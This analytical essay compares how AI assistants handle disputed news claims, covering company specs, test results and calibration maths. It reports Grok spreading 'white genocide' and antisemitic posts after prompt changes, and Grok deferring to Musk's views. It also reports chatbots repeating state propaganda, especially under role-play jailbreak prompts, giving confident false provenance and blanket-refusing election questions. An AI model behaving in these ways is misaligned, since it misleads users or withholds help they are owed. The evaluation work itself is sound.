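The 2025 Spec also ranked the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking supports giving a verdict only when the evidence is strong. How strong it must be depends on how much worse each response is than the one before it, which the ranking doesn't show.

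Suppose a confident right answer is worth 3 points, a hedged right answer 2, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −2 and a confident wrong answer −6. (These values are invented.) If *p* is the probability that the assistant is right, hedging beats silence when

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 50%.

Confidence beats hedging when

3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 80%.

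If the penalty for a confident error is 3 points instead of 6, the order of the five results stays the same, but the threshold for a confident answer falls from 80% to 50%. Two developers could therefore follow OpenAI's ranking exactly and still disagree about whether an assistant should have called the Patriot story false on the first morning.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's text relies less on rules and more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains the reasons, on the theory that a model trained this way will cope better with unforeseen situations. It therefore has no separate procedure for contested claims, and readers have to infer how Claude should handle them from its norms of honesty.

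Several of these norms favour giving a verdict. The constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", which it defines as "giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". Claude should be willing to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Its confidence in each belief should match the evidence, even where that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should therefore weigh a Defence Ministry's denial or a Security Service's photograph as evidence, but not treat either as conclusive just because it is official.

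Other norms favour leaving the conclusion to the user. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reason their way to their own conclusions. Askell and colleagues argue that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them all towards its views could have an outsized effect on society. This concern doesn't apply to a human expert. If one newspaper columnist misjudges a claim, others may get it right, but if a model misjudges it, everyone who asks that model may get the same error.

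Askell and colleagues limit this reticence by letting Claude give its own opinion and call a claim false. Under the constitution, Claude should be factually accurate on political topics, use neutral terms, and give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The word "empirical" matters for contested claims because it lets Claude survey positions on a question of fact when the people who have studied it disagree, as they do about the origin of COVID-19. The monastery fire would qualify only if the accused government's denial were enough to break a consensus, and then any government could turn a settled fact into an open question by issuing a statement.

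The constitution also restricts answers that only show provenance. Claude must not create a false impression through "technically true statements", selective emphasis or misleading implicature (what a statement suggests without asserting it). An answer that quoted UNESCO's statement about the monastery and left out ICOMOS, which named Russia, could be accurate in every sentence and still break this rule. But Claude may answer within a framework that is clear from the context. The constitution's example is explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. By the same logic, if a user asks what Russia's Defence Ministry said about the fire, Claude can simply report it, but a user who asks whether the ministry was right needs more than that.

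The constitution suggests that an assistant asked "is this report Russian disinformation?" should answer directly and give the evidence when it is clear, and describe the disagreement when it isn't. OpenAI's rules suggest much the same approach.

### Grok and Gemini

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after somebody changed one without authorisation and Grok started raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The prompt that xAI then released told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July 2025 xAI added more. For current events, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. It was also not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, a line xAI removed within days, after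 Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

These instructions favour verdicts, since an assistant can't decide that a politically incorrect claim is well substantiated without judging it. But they also start from a general distrust of the media, which is an unusual way to weigh sources. It lowers the weight of news agencies with correspondents in Kyiv and puts them closer to anonymous Telegram channels with none. Distrust is reasonable in narrower cases, such as when a report has a single anonymous source. Looking for "all parties" has a similar weakness, because a party that publishes five incompatible stories can fill more of the search results than one that publishes a single account.

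Later that month, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI then added an instruction that answers should come from Grok's independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The published prompt hadn't told Grok to consult Musk, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

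Google has relied more on presenting different positions. In its public overview of the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should offer a wide range of viewpoints on matters that neither primary sources nor well-established expert consensus can verify. Because this rule depends on the evidence, it would allow a verdict on the drone. Google has also been more willing than OpenAI to stop its assistant from discussing a subject. Before the 2024 elections, it restricted election questions in Gemini, which told users to try Google Search instead, even for some simple factual questions. OpenAI's 2025 Spec would have counted that kind of refusal as an agenda. Yet Gemini went further than Google's rule required when NPR tested it on the monastery, attributing the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign and stating a motive.

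The table shows what the published texts imply for each kind of question. The entries for Grok and Gemini rest on shorter texts, and those for Grok date from 2025.

| Assistant | A disputed fact with strong evidence | A disputed fact with thin or conflicting evidence | A question of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | State the best-supported position | Describe significant views in proportion, and admit uncertainty | Give context without a stance, except on basic rights |
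| Claude | Say plainly what is false | State the uncertainty and represent several perspectives | Offer balance and be wary of promoting a view |
| Grok | Make the substantiated claim, even if it is unpopular | Search for sources from all parties | Search for sources from all parties |
| Gemini | Answer from primary sources or expert consensus | Give a range of viewpoints | Give a range of viewpoints |

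The last column may matter less in practice than the attention it gets suggests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked factual questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stood on an issue, and some of the answers will be in dispute.

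### The US rules on "unbiased" AI

The US government has added requirements for the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for large language models. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

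The order binds federal agencies and affects companies only through their contracts with those agencies. A company can still sell the public a chatbot that violates both principles. If it sells one to an agency and doesn't fix a violation in reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the system. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which may well include the tools analysts use to study Russian claims.

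The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's capabilities and limits, and must give users a way to report answers that break the principles. They don't have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Because the principles rest on an executive order, a later president can withdraw them without Congress.

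For a contested claim, the order's truth-seeking principle implies that an assistant should give a verdict where the evidence is good and state its uncertainty where it isn't. But the customer may be a party to the dispute. The White House's website presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19, while the intelligence agencies that favour a laboratory origin have mostly done so with low confidence. An assistant that followed the order would have to tell a federal employee that the question is unresolved. A vendor might not feel free to sell such an assistant, since the agency that judges whether the answer was neutral reports to the president.

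### Answering without steering

Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the assistant should give clear answers where the facts are clear, but should support the user's explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". These instructions seemed to conflict, because useful answers influence conclusions. For example, someone who believed the Patriot story may stop believing it after reading about the drone parts.

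Most of the contradiction disappears if the rule against steering is about motives and methods. OpenAI defined steering as the assistant pursuing its own agenda through means such as psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Askell and colleagues similarly allow Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence and giving sound arguments. A user who asks whether a claim is true and gets a true answer with reasons has not been steered in this sense. A one-word "false" is harder to defend, because the user has to take it on trust. On this reading, both companies' rules favour a verdict with its evidence over a verdict alone or sources alone.

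OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". A model that overstated the case against a Russian claim to protect public debate would be pursuing that goal autonomously, so the good cause would not excuse it. The October 2026 Spec applies similar reasoning to individuals, warning in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement for theirs. The passage is about people's wishes, not facts. But a user who asks "is this true?" has already said what they want, so the passage also bears on an assistant that withholds a verdict because it has decided that users should work things out for themselves.

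The companies also differ on who may change these defaults. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave an example in which the model follows a developer's instruction to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, although the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited some kinds of deception, and the company ruled out outside customisation of ChatGPT that would bias answers where people expect objectivity. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude switch off balanced perspectives, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice, but they can't have it give users false information that could deceive them. Anthropic's constitution would therefore not allow a state broadcaster to have Claude repeat the Patriot story as fact. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model might have complied, because an explicit instruction from a developer could override even the rule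 against lying. OpenAI would then have had to stop the broadcaster by enforcing its usage policies.

None of these texts gives AI assistants a fixed scale that ties words such as "likely" to probabilities, as Directive 203 does for analysts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The flat Earth and Tiananmen Square examples have the same fault as guides to contested claims, because the evidence on both was settled long ago. To train a model for the first hours after a missile strike, a developer would need examples in which the best answer changes within hours as new evidence arrives.

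## How often are AI verdicts right?

Chatbots that can search the web now reject most of the state-backed falsehoods that researchers put to them. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a second question that assumed the story was true and asked why it had happened. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which on average debunked the story about three-quarters of the time.

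The margin of error on that average is somewhere between about 6 and about 22 percentage points either way. The lower figure treats all 180 answers, from six chatbots answering 30 questions each, as independent. But the answers concern only 15 stories, and a story with few good sources will lead several chatbots to answer wrongly. The higher figure assumes that the answers about each story are either all right or all wrong. The data are enough to conclude that chatbots usually handle such stories correctly, but not to rank one chatbot above another.

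All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Users also ask about true reports that sound like propaganda, and the test did not measure how often chatbots wrongly dismiss those.

### Verdicts compared with a page of links

NPR ran the same questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, which allows a comparison between AI verdicts and a bare list of links. In this comparison, which counted only outright failures, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Both standards were lenient, since a single late caveat in an answer or a single sound link on a page was enough to avoid a failure.

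The chatbots' answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines linked to them, so avoiding state media doesn't explain the chatbots' advantage. They probably did better because they read the pages and discounted the bad ones, which search engine users have to do themselves. The chatbots didn't always succeed. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

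The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them and showed only links. Some first answers may fail because the chatbot didn't check its sources carefully, rather than because evidence was lacking. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better response when the user asks it to look at the sources again.

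Links are only the most basic way to show where a claim comes from, though. NPR didn't test answers that trace a story's origin and set out the evidence without giving a verdict.

### What counts as a failure

To code each answer, NPR asked three things about it:

- Did it begin with a direct, accurate yes or no, or directly challenge a misleading premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
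- Did it ultimately reach the correct conclusion?

An answer with three yeses was a "debunk", one with three noes was a complete "fail", and one with any mixture was "muddled". Only debunks counted as successes. NPR judged each answer's gist and central facts, not every sentence.

An answer that only shows where a claim comes from can't pass this test, however good. An answer on the Kyiv monastery that opened with who had blamed whom, then described the drone wreckage and stopped, would get a no, a yes and a no, which NPR would have called muddled and counted as a failure. Google therefore had some grounds to complain that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, because the rule is based on the assumption that a good answer contains a verdict. Google may also be right that the questions are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, but people who have just seen a propaganda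 story are the ones most likely to ask about it.

The complaint is weaker when the context misleads, as when Meta AI wrongly attributed the story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to *Le Point*. Its answer included an accurate caveat under the heading "Context & caveats", but only after several paragraphs that treated the story as a real magazine's reporting. The caveat addressed only the lack of official confirmation, not whether the magazine had published the story. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse an answer that repeats disinformation first.

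Other researchers have used stricter standards. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If a chatbot correctly called a story false but got a date wrong, Forum AI would count an error and NPR a success. The chatbots in the two tests may therefore be of similar quality, despite the different results.

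### Before and after a fact-check exists

Many of NPR's stories had been circulating for weeks or months, long enough for others to debunk them online. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on claims at an earlier stage. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their fact-check, then again afterwards. In five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after it. Full Fact doesn't compare these with the total number of questions, so they show what kinds of mistakes chatbots make but not how often they make them.

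Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 involved pictures or video. Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of a children's funeral in Iran as real. Grok mistook a clip of a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said the same clip matched footage of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024.

ChatGPT's answer gave the wrong provenance, naming an outlet, a date and a street. An assistant that withheld all verdicts could have given the same answer, and those details would have made it more convincing. Chatbots also made the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. A test made up only of false stories would miss this kind of error.

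Publishing the fact-checks helped, but not reliably. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair window as real corrected itself afterwards, but Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to call the market footage AI-generated. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer interface, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before they were published. OpenAI also objected to the developer interface, and added that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. A model that can't see a picture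 has to judge it from whatever text it can find.

Chatbots do better on well-documented subjects. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored the answers to 22 of those questions, on UK topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic topics. The recurring weaknesses were presenting outdated facts as current and giving one rule for the whole UK when its four nations have different ones.

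In an older case, a single correction changed many of Grok's answers. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined Grok's 312 replies to people who asked about the video. Before a community note (a correction that X users write and rate) appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some replies still called the footage real.

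Grok was much steadier on a rumour that came without a video. A post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. The right verdict was "undecided", and in more than 170 replies Grok consistently said that it couldn't verify the claim.

The 31% figure is for Grok in mid-2025, but Grok also relied on human fact-checkers during the 2026 war with Iran. ASL19, the organisation that runs the Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh, reports in *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) that Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on 28 February, when the war began, and 214 times the next day. Many of these replies concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff at a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts claimed that the pictures came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, and others blamed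 a misfired Iranian missile. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeated the finding.

ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* (2026), written a month into the war, reports that Grok often got the time and place of footage wrong and changed its answer depending on the wording or language of the question. ASL19 looked only at replies that cited its own fact-checker, so these are likely among Grok's better ones.

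### How closely do chatbots agree with fact-checkers?

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must be wrong in each of those cases, so at least 6.8% of the two bots' combined verdicts on the posts they both rated were wrong. The real figure is probably higher, since both bots can make the same mistake.

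Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time, so the bots were about six to ten points short of the human rate. Versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the human rate. How a company sets up its public bot may therefore matter as much as the model inside it.

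The verdicts also affect what people believe. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But reactions to Grok differed by political party when participants knew its name.

Matthew DeVerna, Harry Yan and two co-authors tried to find out what holds chatbots back. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated and asked for the matching label on its six-step scale. They scored the results with a measure called F1, which combines two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of a model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it:

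F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

One model never used "Pants on Fire" wrongly (precision 1.00) but missed 36% of the claims that should have had that label (recall 0.64), probably because it called most of them merely "False". Its F1 for the label was 0.78. The overall score is the average over all six labels, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | No help | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
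|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The software gave each model the six curated summaries that best matched the claim, drawn from a database of PolitiFact's articles. This raised the score by an average of 233% across all the models. Versions of the models built to reason at length before answering gained far less, about 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's Gemini models, perhaps because they seldom found anything to cite.

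DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. The experiment shows that chatbots can use an existing fact-check, which is much easier than judging raw evidence. The models tested are also old, from 2024 and early 2025.

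Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the same conclusion in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC reports. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right. In more than 70% of the errors, the chatbot had found no relevant page or one with different details. The chatbots almost always answered correctly when they found the right source.

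These scores are an upper limit on accuracy for contested claims. In a one-day check without the answer options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. The questions also asked for details that nobody disputes, such as which city hosted the second round of peace talks between Russia and Ukraine.

### When chatbots stopped refusing

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports the widely repeated finding that leading chatbots gave false information in 18% of their responses on news topics in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as companies connected them to web search. The remaining responses were debunks, and their share rose from 51% to 65%.

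| Month | Repeated the falsehood | Gave no answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

With refusals excluded, as in the last column, the false share rose from 26% to 35% over the year, well short of doubling. For every 100 questions, users got 14 more debunks and 17 more false answers than a year earlier. They were better off only if a false answer does less harm than a correct one does good. OpenAI's ranking of answers suggests the opposite, since it rates a confident error as worse than no answer.

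The middle row comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Chatbots repeated falsehoods 20% of the time in July and 35% in August, but they are unlikely to have become that much worse in a few weeks. NewsGuard tests them on claims that are in the news, and some months' claims are harder than others, which is a reason to distrust any single month's rate. By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

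### Language, wording and the choice of claims

NewsGuard's rates also include questions from people who want a false answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that NewsGuard used neutral prompts, leading prompts, and prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. NPR used none of the third type, which is one reason the chatbots it tested look better.

In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven false or manipulative stories, collecting 504 answers in Armenian, Russian and English. The chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of their answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of their answers to leading ones. The rate was 53.3% when the prompt told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue the case. Including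 the role-play prompts raises the average to about 22%, nearly four times the rate for neutral and leading questions combined. But someone who requests propaganda isn't asking for a verdict and won't be deceived by the result, though they may do harm with it.

Chatbots did slightly better on leading questions than on neutral ones in Armenia, but far worse in the BBC test. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events and let the chatbots answer that there was insufficient information. The four chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 did worst and accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

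The two results are compatible because the falsehoods were of different kinds. "Why is Europe helping to rig Armenia's elections?" is a plainly loaded question, and a chatbot can recognise that. One of the BBC questions asked what share of a policy programme the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation". The figure was real, but it came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Few people would notice this error, and probably nobody has debunked it. Because the error is about the source, an assistant that only reports who said what is as vulnerable to it as one that gives verdicts.

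The score understates how often a user would have had some warning. In its reasoning, Claude noticed 78% of the false details, but it chose the correct option only 46% of the time. In an ordinary conversation, a user might have read Claude's objection even if the final answer was wrong.

Language affects the sources a chatbot finds. Charlene Lin and Isis Blachez of NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods for *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026). They report that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of such a petition. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. However, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's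 chatbot did worse in English.

In the BBC test, accuracy was 79% in Hindi and at least 89% in the five other languages. Chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, they gave the 10–12% found in English sources instead of the 7% in the BBC's Hindi article. The researchers sent their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear. An answer that named its source would at least have let a reader who knew the 7% figure see where the difference came from.

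The subject of a claim can matter more than the language. Lin and Blachez found that chatbots repeated falsehoods about Taiwan 35% of the time and falsehoods aimed at the West 20% of the time. They think this is likely because few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media supply much of what a chatbot finds.

One story accounted for 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions in the Armenian test, and the other six stories accounted for only one. The story claimed that world-famous artists had criticised the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. It began with doctored videos of two rock singers, but the chatbots were asked whether any internationally renowned artists had criticised him, and some named other people. Hovhannisyan and colleagues marked these answers wrong because they could find no such criticism. Failing to find criticism is weaker evidence than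 proof that a video is fake, since a remark in an old interview could turn up later.

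## Can an assistant tell when it is sure enough?

Chatbots now get most of these verdicts right, but users can't easily tell which ones are wrong. An assistant could help by giving a verdict only when its confidence passes a set threshold, and otherwise showing only where the claim comes from. Researchers call this selective answering. It depends on calibration, which is how closely the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

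### Scoring a stated probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose an assistant says it is 90% sure of each of ten verdicts, and seven are right. Each right verdict adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, which gives

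(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25.

An assistant that always said 50% would also score 0.25, whatever the outcomes, so overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of being right seven times in ten. If the overconfident assistant had said 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21.

An assistant that said 70% every time would be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence would be useless for selective answering, because the seven right verdicts would get the same number as the three wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In the example it is 20 percentage points.

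A low Brier score can also be misleading. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) recommends comparing it with the score a forecaster would get from the base rate alone. A program that gave each of NPR's 15 false stories a 2% chance of being true would have scored 0.0004 without reading any of them.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, their stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34% and their accuracy was about 10%.

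Newer models aren't always better at judging how sure to be. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.37 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent Chinese models on medical questions without web search. They got 87–96% of the standard questions right but only 31–58% of the specialist ones. Their AUROC on the specialist questions was 0.41–0.61, so their confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

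Part of the cause is how companies train assistants. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the training that turns them into assistants, and worse afterwards, even when their accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Different training can undo some of this. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model that learned to state its confidence still got about 36% of its answers right, but its Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.50 to 0.17. Stating 36% confidence every time would have scored 0.23, so the model had learned to separate some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

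Developers can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), so a developer can compare the probabilities of "true" and "false" where the verdict appears. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) combined this with a test of the model's reasoning. The model explained the claim once assuming it was true and once assuming it was false, and a second model measured how far the explanations contradicted each other. Compared with simply asking the model, the combination cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error on scientific claims from 23.5 to 12.9 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini's error on claims that require several documents from 39.4 to 20.8 points.

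Token probabilities are much less useful when a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because the verdict only repeats the conclusion the model has already argued for. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found that the lowest verdict probability in 279 fact-checking responses was 0.99998. When models had to answer in a fixed format, *VERDI* (2026) found that at least 99.4% of the probabilities were above 0.999. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, found that confidence based on token probabilities was also poor at separating true claims from false ones in languages with few training resources.

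A developer can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 45 out of 50 answers are "false", the confidence is 90%. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind used 50 samples per sentence in a study of human raters and found the results fairly well calibrated. This method would probably have flagged Grok's answers about the Tel Aviv airport video, because they changed within a minute. But it multiplies the computation needed for every question, and it can't detect an error that all the samples share, as when every search finds the same false story.

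### When the evidence conflicts

On settled claims, a current model with web search makes so few mistakes that letting it decline to answer has little benefit. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and common misconceptions. With ordinary web search, it got 93 right and had a Brier score of 0.021. Yang's own system, which could also answer "uncertain", did so for six claims and got 87 of the other 89 right. Each version made two mistakes, so declining six claims didn't reduce the number of errors.

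Models do much worse when the evidence conflicts. Xu tested them on 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators had labelled the evidence for these claims as conflicting or cherry-picked. The models received the evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 29% of the claims, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30%, and two open models on 21% and 48%. These rates are low because the prompt pushed the models towards "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt, every model took a side on about 60% of the claims. On 35 other claims with insufficient evidence, the models took a side 9–29% of the time, even with the first prompt.

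A confidence threshold doesn't reliably stop an assistant from taking a side when the evidence conflicts. Xu measured the stated confidence of a panel of three older models, which had a calibration error of only 7 points on clear-cut claims. Its average confidence was 93% when it correctly took a side and 90% when it took a side despite conflicting evidence. A 90% threshold would have let through 16 of its 28 unjustified verdicts while blocking some correct ones. In one of the 28, the panel was 96% confident that the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but not for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods.

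When Xu asked the models separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. An assistant could therefore check for conflicting evidence as a separate step instead of relying on confidence alone. Xu tried a version of this with another model as the checker, but the improvement over a confidence threshold was small enough to be due to chance. Xu also planned an independent human review of the claims' labels but didn't complete it, so some of these claims may have had a clear answer.

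Contradictory search results have a similar effect. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models a passage with the right answer, then added two passages that supported a wrong one. The calibration error rose by about a third, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed. Irrelevant passages made them more confident. Commercial assistants use much larger models and may do better, but they face a similar conflict when a search for the monastery fire returns one page about a drone and several about a Patriot missile.

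### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs 4, and showing the provenance alone is worth *v*. If *p* is the probability that the verdict is right, the expected value of giving it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4.

A verdict pays when this is greater than *v*, which means

*p* > (4 + *v*) ÷ 5.

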